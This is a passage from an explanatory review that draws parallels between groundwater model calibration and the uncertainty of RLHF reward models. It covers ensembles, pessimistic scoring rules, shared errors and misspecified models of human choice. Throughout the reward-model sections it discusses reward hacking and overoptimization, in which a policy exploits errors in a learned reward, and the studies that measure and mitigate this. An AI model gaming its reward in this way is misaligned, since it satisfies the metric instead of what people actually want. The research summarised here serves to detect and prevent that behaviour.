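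In larger models, finding the true minimum or maximum can take far too long because Darcy's law multiplies two unknowns, transmissivity and the slope of the head. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva replace each product with four linear inequalities, known as a McCormick relaxation, which a computer can handle much faster. For example, a transmissivity of 200 and a slope of 0.002 give a flow of 0.4. If transmissivity can range from 100 to 300 and the slope from 0.001 to 0.003, the inequalities allow any flow from 0.3 to 0.5 for that pair of values. Because the inequalities never exclude a true solution, the resulting bounds may be too wide but not too narrow. Narrower bounds give tighter inequalities, so the program repeats the calculation until the bounds stop improving.

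In the row of ten cells, this took two rounds and 1.2 seconds. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva then drew 1,000 exact solutions using a method that works only for such simple cases, and all of them lay within the bounds. They also ran a standard Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler. After 100,000 samples, it had covered on average about 87 percent of the calculated ranges when they allowed head errors of around 10 centimetres, but only 45 percent when they allowed around a millimetre.

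These figures show that samples can miss extreme solutions even in a very small model, but not that the sampler's probabilities were equally wrong. A Bayesian sampler should rarely visit improbable values, so it could miss the ends of a range and still give a good 90 percent interval. Whether the extremes or the probabilities matter depends on the decision. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva have in mind a regulator who must show that a pumping rate is safe for every admissible set of parameters.

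Ramgraber and Bestuzheva's second test used a grid of 25 cells with uniform transmissivity, a source in one corner, a sink in the opposite corner and one known head in the centre. The basic method did not narrow the limits on transmissivity or on any unknown head. The inequalities allowed water to flow from low head to high head, and so in circles, which is physically impossible. Requiring the flows around every loop to cancel made the bounds on the heads useful, but this rule holds only if transmissivity is the same everywhere. A more general remedy is to specify in advance the direction of flow between each pair of neighbouring cells.

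They used this remedy in the third test, which covered five days in a small aquifer with a pumping well and three observation points. The bounds on heads narrowed the most, those on transmissivity only slightly, and those on storage capacity not at all. The calculation required about 187,000 optimizations and took 71.7 hours on sixteen processor cores. They note that most of the benefit came in the first five of the 25 rounds, so a shorter run would have been nearly as good. But if a model had ten times as many unknowns and each optimization took ten times as long, the same calculation would take almost ten months.

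The flow directions in this test came from the same simulation that supplied the measurements, so they were certain to be correct. Ramgraber and Bestuzheva acknowledge that in a real aquifer, a wrong direction could exclude the true solution and make the bounds unreliable.

Interval bounds would suit a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Limits of acceptability on the score gaps are then linear in the weights, so developers would not need the McCormick relaxation. In the accuracy and length example, suppose each weight must lie between 0 and 1 and their sum between 0.6 and 1.5. The score of the longer new answer minus that of the more accurate one can then be anything from −1 to 3, so the data do not determine which should rank higher. A deep network is much harder to bound because each layer multiplies uncertain weights by the uncertain outputs of the layer before, and every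 relaxed product can widen the bounds.

### Training models to disagree

Hybrid models, which combine neural networks with physical equations, are closer to reward models in their size and training. In *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) studied a global model of water and carbon in which neural networks supply uncertain parameters. Its training data include the total water that evaporates from land, but not how much comes from plants through transpiration and how much from soil and wet leaves. An overestimate of one can therefore compensate for an underestimate of the other.

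A common way to look for such ambiguity is to train several copies of a model from different random seeds. When Gikalo and colleagues trained ten copies this way, the lowest and highest estimates of the share of transpiration differed by only about 3 percentage points. Someone who saw only this ensemble might conclude that the data almost determined the share.

They then trained ten copies at the same time, with a second objective that pushed each copy's average transpiration away from that of its nearest neighbours. They removed any part of this push that would change the error on the observations, which protects the fit at least for small steps.

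The order of operations matters because AdamW, the optimizer they used, rescales the step for each weight separately. Suppose the observation error increases equally with two weights, so its gradient is (1, 1). A push of (1, −1) does not change the error. If the optimizer shrinks the second step to a tenth, the push becomes (1, −0.1), which does. Gikalo and colleagues therefore rescale the push first and then remove the harmful part, which leaves (0.55, −0.55). They call the method NANO and compare it with two earlier ways to combine objectives, PCGrad and Bloop:

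| Training method | Median test error | Worst test error | Range in the share of transpiration (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds only | 1.919 | 2.130 | 3 |
| PCGrad | 1.887 | 2.163 | 62 |
| Bloop | 2.135 | 2.429 | 34 |
| NANO | 1.876 | 2.034 | 49 |

NANO produced a range about 16 times as wide as random seeds did, and every NANO copy fitted the test data better than the worst random-seed copy. PCGrad produced an even wider range, but its worst copies fitted no better than the worst random-seed copy. PCGrad's average worst error was only 1.5 percent higher than with random seeds, so whether the extra range counts as equifinality depends on how much error is accepted, much as it does in GLUE.

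The data may allow a wider range than this, because the copies repel only their nearest neighbours and training may not reach every solution. However, a share of transpiration can fit these data well and still be unrealistic, so other measurements might rule out the extremes.

Of these methods, this one would need the fewest changes to work on a reward model. It requires only that the training error and the chosen quantity change smoothly with the weights. Gikalo and colleagues expect it to transfer to other models, though they tested it on only one. Developers could train several reward models on the same preferences and push apart, for example, the average bonus each gives to answers written as lists. If the bonuses moved far apart while the models still predicted people's choices equally well, the data would not determine how much people like lists.

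This would require an extra backward pass (the calculation that finds how each weight affects an objective) for every copy at every step, and all the copies would have to train together. Developers would also have to choose the quantity in advance. Training reward models to disagree about lists might reveal nothing about an unusual writing style that nobody had thought to check, and an optimizer could still find that style.

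## What reward model ensembles detect and miss

To judge how far to trust a reward model, developers often train several and compare their scores. Similar scores for an answer suggest that the preference data determine its reward, while widely different scores suggest that they don't. By hydrology's standard, this inference is sound only if the ensemble covers the range of rewards that fit the data. Models that differ only through random choices in one training procedure may cover very little of that range.

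### How developers build an ensemble

Reward models can differ in several ways, but the members of an ensemble always have something in common:

| What differs between members | What the members share |
|---|---|
| Small scoring networks, called heads, on one frozen language model | Every feature that the heads receive |
| Seed for reward training, which sets the last layer's starting weights and the order of the data | The pretrained model and the comparisons |
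| Bootstrap sample, a random selection of the comparisons | The pretrained model and the kinds of answers that people compared |
| Pretraining seed | Architecture, source of the text, comparisons |
| Family of base model | The comparisons |

Using several heads on a shared language model takes the least compute, because the model runs only once for each answer. Gleave and Irving (2022) trained a bootstrap ensemble in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They randomly gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, so every member trained on about half the data. Varying the pretraining seed, as Eisenstein and colleagues did, takes far more compute, because developers must pretrain a new language model for each seed.

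The developers then need a rule for turning several scores into one reward, such as the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation or variance. The minimum gives an answer a high reward only if every member scores it highly.

### Aligning the scores

Before combining scores, developers have to remove the constant that each reward model can add to its scores for every answer to a prompt. For example, if one model scores answers A and B at 0.5 and −0.5, and another scores them at −1 and 1, then the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus one standard deviation all favour B. Subtracting 10 from both of the first model's scores does not change the choices it predicts, but it makes that model's score the minimum for both answers. The minimum then favours A, and the second model has no influence on it. The mean minus one standard deviation also favours A, because the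 standard deviation is 6.0 for A and 8.1 for B, while the mean still favours B.

The constant added to a model's scores can vary from prompt to prompt, so giving every model the same overall average doesn't remove it. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that such offsets add to the measured disagreement even when the models agree about which answers are better. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, uses the centring penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues and calls this a crucial step that developers often overlook. However, its search for the best settings selected a penalty of zero for three of ten base models.

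### Agreement without evidence

In the example of accuracy and length, the preference data determine only that the two weights add up to 1. Suppose a developer sets the score of a baseline answer to zero in every reward model and considers two replacements, a long answer and a balanced one. The long answer has one unit less accuracy than the baseline and three units more length. The balanced answer has half a unit more of each, so it scores 0.5 under any weights that fit the data.

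Five reward models that all start at (0, 0) end at (0.5, 0.5), because gradient descent changes both weights equally. Each scores the long answer at 1, so the standard deviation of their scores is zero. Shuffling the data doesn't change this, and bootstrap sampling has little effect because every pair in every sample still has equal differences in accuracy and length. Bootstrap sampling can slightly change the sum of the weights, but the two weights remain equal.

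Five other reward models start far apart and end at (0.1, 0.9), (0.3, 0.7), (0.5, 0.5), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1). They fit the labels just as well, but score the long answer at 2.6, 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.6, respectively.

| Rule | Long answer, members with the same start | Long answer, members spread out | Balanced answer, either ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.5 |
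| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

Every rule chooses the long answer when the ensemble members share a starting point, but the two cautious rules choose the balanced answer when the members are spread out. If people care only about accuracy, the long answer's true score is −1, which is lower than the score any of the five models gave it. So the spread-out ensemble does not span all the solutions, but it spans enough of them for the cautious rules to avoid the mistake of choosing the long answer.

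The ensemble's spread depends on how widely the initial weights vary. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses linear models that have more weights than data points and start from random weights with standard deviation α. Gradient descent preserves this initial randomness along the null space. In the example, this gives the long answer's score a standard deviation of 2.8α, or 0.03 points if α is 0.01. A developer whose prior uncertainty about each weight was 0.5 should expect 1.4 points, fifty times as much. Comparing predictions with the labels cannot detect this error, because ensembles with either initial spread fit the labels perfectly.

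*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) addresses this by drawing a different sample from an explicit prior for each ensemble member and penalizing the member for moving away from it. A variant adds a fixed random function to each network and trains the network so that their sum fits the data. The members then continue to differ where the data don't constrain them. The method resembles null-space Monte Carlo, and both depend on a plausible prior.

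### Early experiments

Gleave and Irving wanted to use disagreement among ensemble members to decide which pairs of summaries people should label next. Their reward models had 417 million parameters and all started from the same pretrained model, except for a randomly initialized last layer. Over 4,096 labels, choosing the pairs on which the members disagreed most was no better than choosing pairs at random.

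To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data and used its predictions as the truth for a second ensemble. The second ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so when it predicted that 70 percent of people would prefer a summary, about 70 percent did. But disagreement among its members was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong, with a rank correlation with the actual error of at most 0.36. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they had all started from the same language model.

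Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reported much better results with the same kind of ensemble. They used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators, so they could measure the true reward of any answer. A language model wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. In some experiments, they reversed 25 percent of these labels at random to imitate human disagreement.

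They then trained five smaller reward models on identical data, changing only the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. With 44 million parameters per model, using the ensemble to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers gave a final gold score about 30 percent higher than using a single reward model. With noisy labels, the improvement was about 75 percent. In the noisy case, scoring answers by the ensemble's mean still allowed some overoptimization, where the gold score eventually fell as the search continued, but scoring them by the minimum or by the mean minus a multiple of the variance did not.

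In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues prevented overoptimization by combining these two cautious rules with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which considerably reduced the policy's performance. When the labels were noisy, the variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold if the policy optimized their mean, but only about 20 percent if the reward included a variance penalty. So even members that shared a starting point disagreed about some answers that an optimizer would otherwise have exploited. Four members worked noticeably better than three, but a fifth added little.

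The artificial labels probably made the task easier. Randomly reversed labels do not favour any kind of answer, so each member may overfit them differently, in which case averaging helps. But if people consistently prefer longer answers, every member learns that preference, and averaging does not remove it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles also helped when the labels came from human comparisons, but errors common to all members remained.

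### What mattered most in RewardUQ

*RewardUQ* compared four ways to estimate uncertainty. One used 20 heads on a frozen language model, and another used eight sets of LoRA matrices, which adapt all the layers of the model. A third repeatedly switched off random parts of a model's final features, a technique called dropout. The fourth used a single linear layer with a Bayesian prior on its weights. If z is the vector of features of an answer, this method gives the variance of its score as

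zᵀ H⁻¹ z, with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, and λ is the inverse of the prior variance.

This formula is closely related to the hydrologists' forecast error variance. In the accuracy and length example, H always equals λ along the null direction, however many pairs are added. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5, λ is 4, and the null direction contributes 8/4 = 2 to the variance of the long answer's score, so the standard deviation is again 1.4. The Bayesian layer therefore detects ambiguity that an ensemble with a shared starting point misses, but only among the features that the frozen model supplies. *RewardUQ* chose λ from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 by testing on held-out pairs from the same dataset, which contain little information about directions that the training pairs do not constrain.

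Each method produces an interval around each score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers do not overlap. If a is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT the share that it ranks correctly with confidence, and CF the share that it ranks wrongly with confidence, the comparison uses the score

CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

A model that ranks 80 percent of pairs correctly, with CT at 40 percent and CF at 4 percent, scores 0.37. If the same model reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and the score would rise to 0.40. Because the formula can favour a model that reports no uncertainty, the comparison first discards settings with poorly calibrated probabilities or intervals.

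The starting model and its size affected the score more than the choice of method. The base models were Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork reward models already trained on about 26 million comparisons. Starting from Skywork helped the heads and the Bayesian layer most, which cannot change the features they receive. Both did worse than LoRA and dropout when starting from an ordinary Qwen model. The Bayesian layer was best in most settings, but the heads did better on one of the three training datasets.

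Calibration differed less between methods. For two representative base models, the average gap between predicted and observed preferences was below 10 percentage points with every method. Smaller models made more predictions close to 50 percent and were slightly overconfident when they predicted a clear preference. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns in the combined score, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models. The heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had especially unreliable intervals.

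Following the advice to start from a good reward model improves an ensemble's accuracy, but it also gives every member whatever errors that model learned from its 26 million comparisons. The tests used existing pairs of answers from RewardBench and deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so they do not show which method would detect the errors that a policy learns to exploit.

### Pessimism about a distribution of rewards

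The rules for combining scores can look arbitrary, especially the size of the penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one formula. They treat an answer's reward r as a probability distribution instead of a single number, and imagine an adversary who can replace it with a less favourable one. The adversary pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. Under the worst replacement, the effective reward is

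r̃ = −β ln E[exp(−r / β)]

When β is very large, the adversary can change almost nothing and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the minimum. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes exactly

r̃ = μ − σ² / (2β)

which is the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues propose using the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF as β, which removes the need to choose the multiple separately.

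The normal approximation can be poor when a few members strongly disagree with the rest. Suppose eight members score an answer at 2 and two score it at −2, for a mean of 1.2:

| β | Effective reward, exact | Effective reward, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

When β is 0.1, the approximation gives a reward far below every member's score. This matters in practice because KL weights are often small. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01. At that weight, the proposed default multiplies the variance by 50, whereas they multiplied it by values such as 0.1 and 0.5. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen multiple may compensate for badly calibrated variances. They also acknowledge that β need not have the same value in both uses.

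A small ensemble estimates the variance only roughly. With five members and a normal distribution, the typical error is 71 percent of the true variance, and reducing it to 20 percent would take 51 members. Adding members does not help if they all start at the same point. In the accuracy and length example, the spread-out ensemble has a variance of 1.6, so with β at 1 the long answer's effective reward falls from 1 to 0.2, below the balanced answer's 0.5. The ensemble with a shared start has a variance of zero, so the long answer's effective reward stays at 1 for any β.

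The penalty for uncertainty comes from assuming an adversary, not from the mathematics alone. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same uncertain reward adds the variance term instead of subtracting it, giving μ + σ² / (2β), so uncertainty makes an answer more attractive. Assuming an adversary is reasonable when an optimizer searches for errors in the reward, but the size of the penalty is still a judgement about how badly the reward could be wrong.

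### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab separate each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent and the ensemble has J members, then

variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = (J − 1) / J · Var(u)

If an ensemble has five members, and the shared and member-specific errors each have a variance of 1, the mean's error has a variance of 1.2 and the disagreement is 0.8. If the shared variance rises to 10, the variance of the mean's error rises to 10.2, but the disagreement is still 0.8. Adding members reduces only the member-specific part of the mean's error.

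They also prove that the scores alone cannot identify the error that all members share. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. Quality and shared error enter the scores only as a sum, just as recharge and transmissivity enter the heads only as a ratio. Adding more members of the same kind therefore gives a more precise estimate of the sum but does not separate its parts.

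Any method that uses disagreement to detect bad rewards needs an assumption about shared errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the average error of the reward is bounded by an increasing function of disagreement among models and among annotators. Its method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6 percent in simple grid worlds and simulated robots. In the accuracy and length example, however, models with a shared start all give a score of 1 when the true score could be −1. The bound would have to allow an error of 2 points even where the models agree, so their agreement would not show that the reward is reliable.

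Afrin and Shihab tested five reward models from three families on school mathematics problems whose answers they could check. A small language model wrote 32 candidate solutions to each problem. Averaging all five scores selected a correct solution for 10 percent of the test problems, although at least one candidate was correct for 37 percent. The average was about 3 percentage points better than a single model, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the mean. In a separate test, four models reduced the variance of the error only as much as about 1.5 independent models would have. Because the language model rarely solved these problems, the results may not hold for more capable language models.

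### Conservative training before optimization

Developers can also be cautious before a policy starts optimizing the learned reward, by keeping it close to a reference policy during earlier training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can increase later reward hacking. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Each copy used a different value of β (0.31, 1.00 or 2.38), the parameter that controls how strongly training holds the policy to the reference. They then optimized each copy for the mean score of three reward models trained on bootstrap samples, and checked its answers to mathematics problems.

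As β increased, their measure of hacking damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then to 145.8. They argue that strong conservatism makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve and leads it to exploit errors in the reward models instead. Disagreement among the reward models also rose, from 1.80 to 2.09, even though the answers moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data. A score can therefore seem more reliable when judged by similarity to the training data but less reliable when judged by agreement among the reward models.

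The evidence for the paradox is weak. With three values of β, the damage would rise steadily one time in six even if β had no effect. The later optimization also used a KL penalty proportional to β, so the runs differed in more than their earlier training. The policies' entropies, which measure how varied their answers are, were almost identical, at about 0.81 to 0.82. The derivation in the mathematical appendix has entropy rising with β, the reverse of the proposed explanation.

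The damage measure could also make the least conservative run look safe for purely arithmetic reasons. Sahoo and colleagues divide the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtract the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and add up only the positive differences. In that run, the difference fell to about −3 million. This could happen if the first batch contained no correct answers, because the formula would then divide later accuracy by almost zero. Any later success would make the difference hugely negative and add nothing to the damage. The experiment also does not test cautious ways of combining scores, because the policy optimized the plain mean.

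### The case for and against cheap ensembles

The main argument for ensembles whose members share most of their training is that they need less compute. Twenty heads like those in *RewardUQ* add about 7 million weights to a model with 4 billion, while five separately pretrained models need five times the pretraining compute of one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that even ordinary ensembles need a prohibitive amount of compute when a large policy keeps generating new answers for them to score. It proposes a single reward model with conformal intervals, whose width depends on errors on held-out examples. Conformal guarantees normally require new cases to resemble those examples, but optimization tends to make the policy's answers less like them.

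*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) found that differences in random seeds contributed more to a model's uncertainty than differences in data samples. It concludes that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more effectively than extra data. Its benchmark combines both sources of randomness, but would not include a solution that training never finds, whatever the seed or data sample.

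That omission can be large. In the hybrid model of water and carbon, copies trained to disagree covered a far wider range than copies trained from ordinary random seeds. Nobody has shown that seed ensembles of reward models miss an equally wide range, but a small spread among seeds is not evidence that they don't.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) finds that ensembles of language models become steadily less diverse as their members share a larger fraction of their training before separating. This particularly limits LoRA ensembles, whose members separate only after pretraining. Disagreement among members also fails to reveal errors that occur because every member is too small for the task. But as models grow, these errors shrink faster than disagreement does, so the paper predicts that diverse ensembles will capture a larger share of the uncertainty.

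Making an ensemble's heads different helps more than adding heads. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found in a text classifier that heads with the same settings converged to similar predictions, and that five diverse heads worked better than fifteen identical ones. For reward models, an obvious way to add diversity is to use different base models. An ensemble built on both Llama and Gemma would reveal the difference in values that Christian and colleagues traced to pretraining, while one built on Llama alone could miss it. However, all members of the mixed ensemble would still learn from the same annotators.

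Ensembles of heads on a single frozen model are therefore more useful for flagging unreliable scores than for confirming reliable ones. If 20 heads disagree about an answer, the developer has good reason to distrust its score and has learned this with little extra compute. If they agree, the score may still depend on features they all share from the frozen model. Intermediate designs, such as a few different base models with several heads each, might detect more with a moderate amount of compute. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) considers it an open question whether differences in the last layer alone can recover most of the benefit of a full ensemble. A useful test of this for reward models would have to include answers from policies optimized against the ensemble.

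## Errors in the aquifer model and in the model of human choice

An ensemble can contain only solutions that its forward model allows. If that model leaves out a layer of clay or misrepresents how people choose, it has a structural error that no parameter values can remove. Calibration often hides such an error because some parameters take wrong values that compensate for it.

### Silt on the riverbeds

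Suppose a pumping test in the aquifer between two rivers gives the correct transmissivity, 200, and rainfall records give the correct recharge, 0.001. The model then predicts a head of 0.625 metres at the midpoint. But silt covers both riverbeds, and the water needs extra head to get through it. This raises the head everywhere in the aquifer by 0.625 metres, so the well at the midpoint reads 1.25 metres.

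A modeller who does not know about the silt can match the well by doubling the recharge to 0.002:

| Forecast | True value | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head at the midpoint after recharge halves (metres) | 0.625 | 0.31 | 0.625 |
| Present flow into each metre of riverbank (cubic metres per day) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Calibration corrects the drought forecast, because heads in the real aquifer are proportional to recharge even with the silt. But it also doubles the estimated flow to the rivers, which was correct before calibration.

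With transmissivity known, the null space is empty, so the formula for forecast error variance contains only measurement noise. If the well is accurate to 2 percent, the modeller will report a flow of 1.0 with an error of 2 percent, although the true flow is half that. Measurements from other wells may not reveal the mistake, because the calibrated model's heads are correct to within 2.5 centimetres between 400 and 600 metres from either river. A measurement 10 metres from a river would reveal it, since the model predicts a head of 5 centimetres there and the true head is 65 centimetres.

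*On the concept of model structural error* (2005) notes that modellers can usually assess only the total error in a quantity they have observed. At the midpoint this total is zero, because the errors from the missing silt and the excess recharge cancel.

Wrong parameter values do not prove that a model's structure is wrong. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (Paul and Proistosescu, 2026) generated artificial observations with an atmospheric model and then calibrated the same model to them, so the structure was exactly right. The best-fitting values of the model's 31 parameters greatly reduced the misfit but did not match the true values.

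### A tutorial in which calibration fails

*History Match Freyberg using K*, a tutorial for the calibration software PEST++, uses a modified version of the invented aquifer from Freyberg's class. The model gives the whole aquifer a single hydraulic conductivity, which the software adjusts to fit 24 head readings from two wells. Calibration lowers the misfit, a weighted sum of squared errors, from 29.2 to 3.4 and the conductivity from 5 to 3.2. It also lowers the standard deviation of one forecast, the flow at the river's headwaters, from 322 to 9.5.

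After calibration, none of the four forecast ranges contains the true value, which is known because the tutorial's aquifer is invented. For some of the forecasts, the range before calibration did contain it.

The standard deviations of all four forecasts shrink by the same factor, 34, because the model has only one adjustable parameter. Like the single-zone model in the repetition of Freyberg's exercise, it leaves out local differences in the ground, which can strongly affect forecasts such as the travel time of a water particle.

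A sequel, *History Match Freyberg using K and Recharge*, lets the software adjust past recharge too. The fit improves, the conductivity rises to 4.9 and recharge rises by about 32 percent. The new conductivity is six standard deviations from the old one, using the uncertainty estimated in the first calibration. The forecasts still miss the true values. As expected when calibrating to heads alone, the data cannot separate the two parameters, whose correlation has a magnitude of 0.988. *Manual Trial-and-Error*, another tutorial in the series, finds that a conductivity of 4 with 1.1 times the assumed recharge fits about as well as 10 with twice the assumed recharge, and that both give the wrong flow at the headwaters.

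*History match the Freyberg model using a two parameters K and R* adds river flow measurements and treats future recharge as unknown. The forecast ranges widen, but only some of them now contain the true value. *Manual Trial-and-Error* attributes the failures to using one conductivity for a whole layer. White, Doherty and Hughes (2014), in *Quantifying the predictive consequences of model error with linear subspace analysis*, describe the general problem that simplifying a model biases its predictions and calibration may amplify the bias.

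### A barrier in the wrong place

Compensation can also be harmless. Doherty and Moore (2021), in *Decision-Support Modelling viewed through the lens of Model Complexity*, give the example of two aquifers, one above the other, with a layer of low permeability between them. Pumping from Well A, in the lower aquifer, takes only a little water from a stream at the surface because the layer separates the stream from the well.

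The modellers do not know how important this layer is, so they represent everything as a single aquifer. Calibration then inserts a vertical band of low conductivity between the stream and the well to match the small loss from the stream. A geologist might accept this band, since streams often follow faults and similar features.

If the town doubles its pumping from well A, the model correctly predicts that the stream's loss will double. The barrier has the wrong position and direction but the right strength. If the town instead drills well B into the upper aquifer, on the same side of the false barrier as well A, the model predicts almost no effect on the stream, although nothing in the real aquifer separates well B from the stream.

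Doherty and Moore conclude that compensation does little harm to forecasts that are similar to the calibration data in location and type. More exactly, a forecast is safe if it depends only on combinations of parameters that the same data would determine in a correct model. Calibration can bias a forecast that also depends on the correct model's null space.

Doherty and Moore therefore suggest that modellers may do better to forecast changes than absolute levels, and to leave out data that would force parameters to compensate. For example, modellers may ignore heads near a stream if the model's layers are too coarse to represent the sediments there. In the silt example, a modeller who ignored the well would have estimated the flow to the rivers correctly. Leaving out data increases uncertainty, but Doherty and Moore prefer this to bias because modellers can quantify uncertainty. More informative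 data do not always help. In *On the assimilation of environmental tracer observations for model-based decision support*, Knowling, White and colleagues (2019) found that measurements of tritium could bias the forecasts of a simplified model.

### Several conceptual models

Hydrogeologists often respond to structural uncertainty by building several conceptual models that differ, for example, in the number of layers or in whether a fault blocks the flow. They calibrate each model, then compare or average the forecasts. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gives to the data. The variance of the combined forecast is the average variance within the models plus the variance between them.

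The averaging covers only the structures that somebody proposed. Suppose three teams study Doherty and Moore's site, and all of them assume a single aquifer. One adds a fault beside the stream, another a zone of clay, and the third a gradual change in conductivity. To match the stream's small loss to well A, all three models put some barrier between the wells and the stream. They forecast that pumping 1,000 cubic metres per day from well B will take 40, 50 and 60 cubic metres from the stream. With equal weights, the average is 50 and the standard deviation between the models is 8. If the well actually takes 800 from the stream, the average is badly wrong, and the agreement between the teams makes it look reliable.

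The weights add up to 1 across the three models. The correct two-aquifer structure is not one of them, so its weight is zero and no data can raise it. More data may just move nearly all the weight to the least bad of the three. Modellers could reject all three if none fitted acceptably, but here they all fit.

Doherty and Moore recommend spreading many adjustable parameters throughout a model so that calibration can reveal unexpected patterns. Such a pattern sometimes points to unknown geology and sometimes to a parameter that is compensating for an error. The false barrier would be one of these patterns, and a borehole could show that it did not exist. But even a very flexible model needs a prior, and they note that it is hard to express statistically that an area may contain faults of unknown length and width.

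By this standard, most ensembles of reward models correspond to a single conceptual model. The members have different weights, but developers usually train them all on the assumption that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Wrong assumptions about behaviour

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues that the relationship between preferences and behaviour is too complex for any simple model to capture fully, so such a model will in practice be wrong. It derives exact conditions for how far a person's behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes misleading.

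Some departures do little damage, such as a wrong but uniform noise level, which only rescales the rewards. A small error about patience can matter much more. Suppose someone discounts each step by a factor of 0.98 and is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and another outcome 100 steps later. The later outcome must then be worth 1/0.98^100, or about 7.5. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will infer that it is worth only 2.7. The analyst has mistaken some of the person's impatience for a lower reward, much as the missing silt led to an overestimate of recharge. If an assistant using these inferred rewards must choose between this outcome and one worth 5, with no delay for either, it will choose the one worth 5, even though the person values the other more.

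### Partial return or regret

When people compare two short clips of a robot's behaviour, developers usually assume that they judge each clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards earned during it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best available. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

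V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward that the robot can still earn from a given state.

Suppose a robot is five steps from an exit and every step has a reward of −1. In the first clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. Applying the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula to regret predicts that 98 percent of people will prefer the first clip.

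The models' predictions also differ when an outcome depends on luck. For example, suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a million. Buying the winning ticket has a partial return of nearly a million, but buying a ticket loses 1 on average, so its regret is 1. The regret model therefore predicts that 73 percent of people would prefer buying no ticket to buying the winning one.

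If people judge by regret but a developer assumes they judge by partial return, the inferred reward can compensate perfectly for the mistake. In the robot example, a reward of 0 for each step towards the exit and −2 for each step away reproduces the choices. In general, using the negative of each step's regret as the reward reproduces every choice, so the developer cannot detect the mistake with held-out comparisons. If a second exit then opens two steps away on the robot's other side, the robot should use it, because its true total reward would be −2 instead of −5. Under the inferred reward, the total is −4 for going to the new exit and 0 for going to the old one, so the robot takes the longer route. The old exit is like well A and the new exit is like well B.

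Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret determine a reward with the same best policies as the true one, even if the preferences contain no noise. Preferences based on partial return do not guarantee this if they contain no noise, if the clips have only one step, or if a task can take different numbers of steps. The robot's task is an example of the last case. People who judged by partial return would be indifferent between any two clips of equal length, whether the reward for each step was −1 or +1. But the robot should leave as soon as possible if the reward is −1, and never leave if it is +1.

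These proofs concern how informative each kind of preference would be, not how people judge, so Knox and colleagues also collected human preferences in a grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better, and the resulting policies tended to perform better. This evidence comes from one fairly simple task, in which people could probably recognize good decisions. Knox and colleagues expect that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, and that their training or the labelling interface may influence which they use.

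For a language model, it often makes no difference which of the two models of human choice is used. They agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and have predictable transitions. Complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions. The two could disagree if annotators compared unfinished stretches of an agent's work.

### Reward and planner

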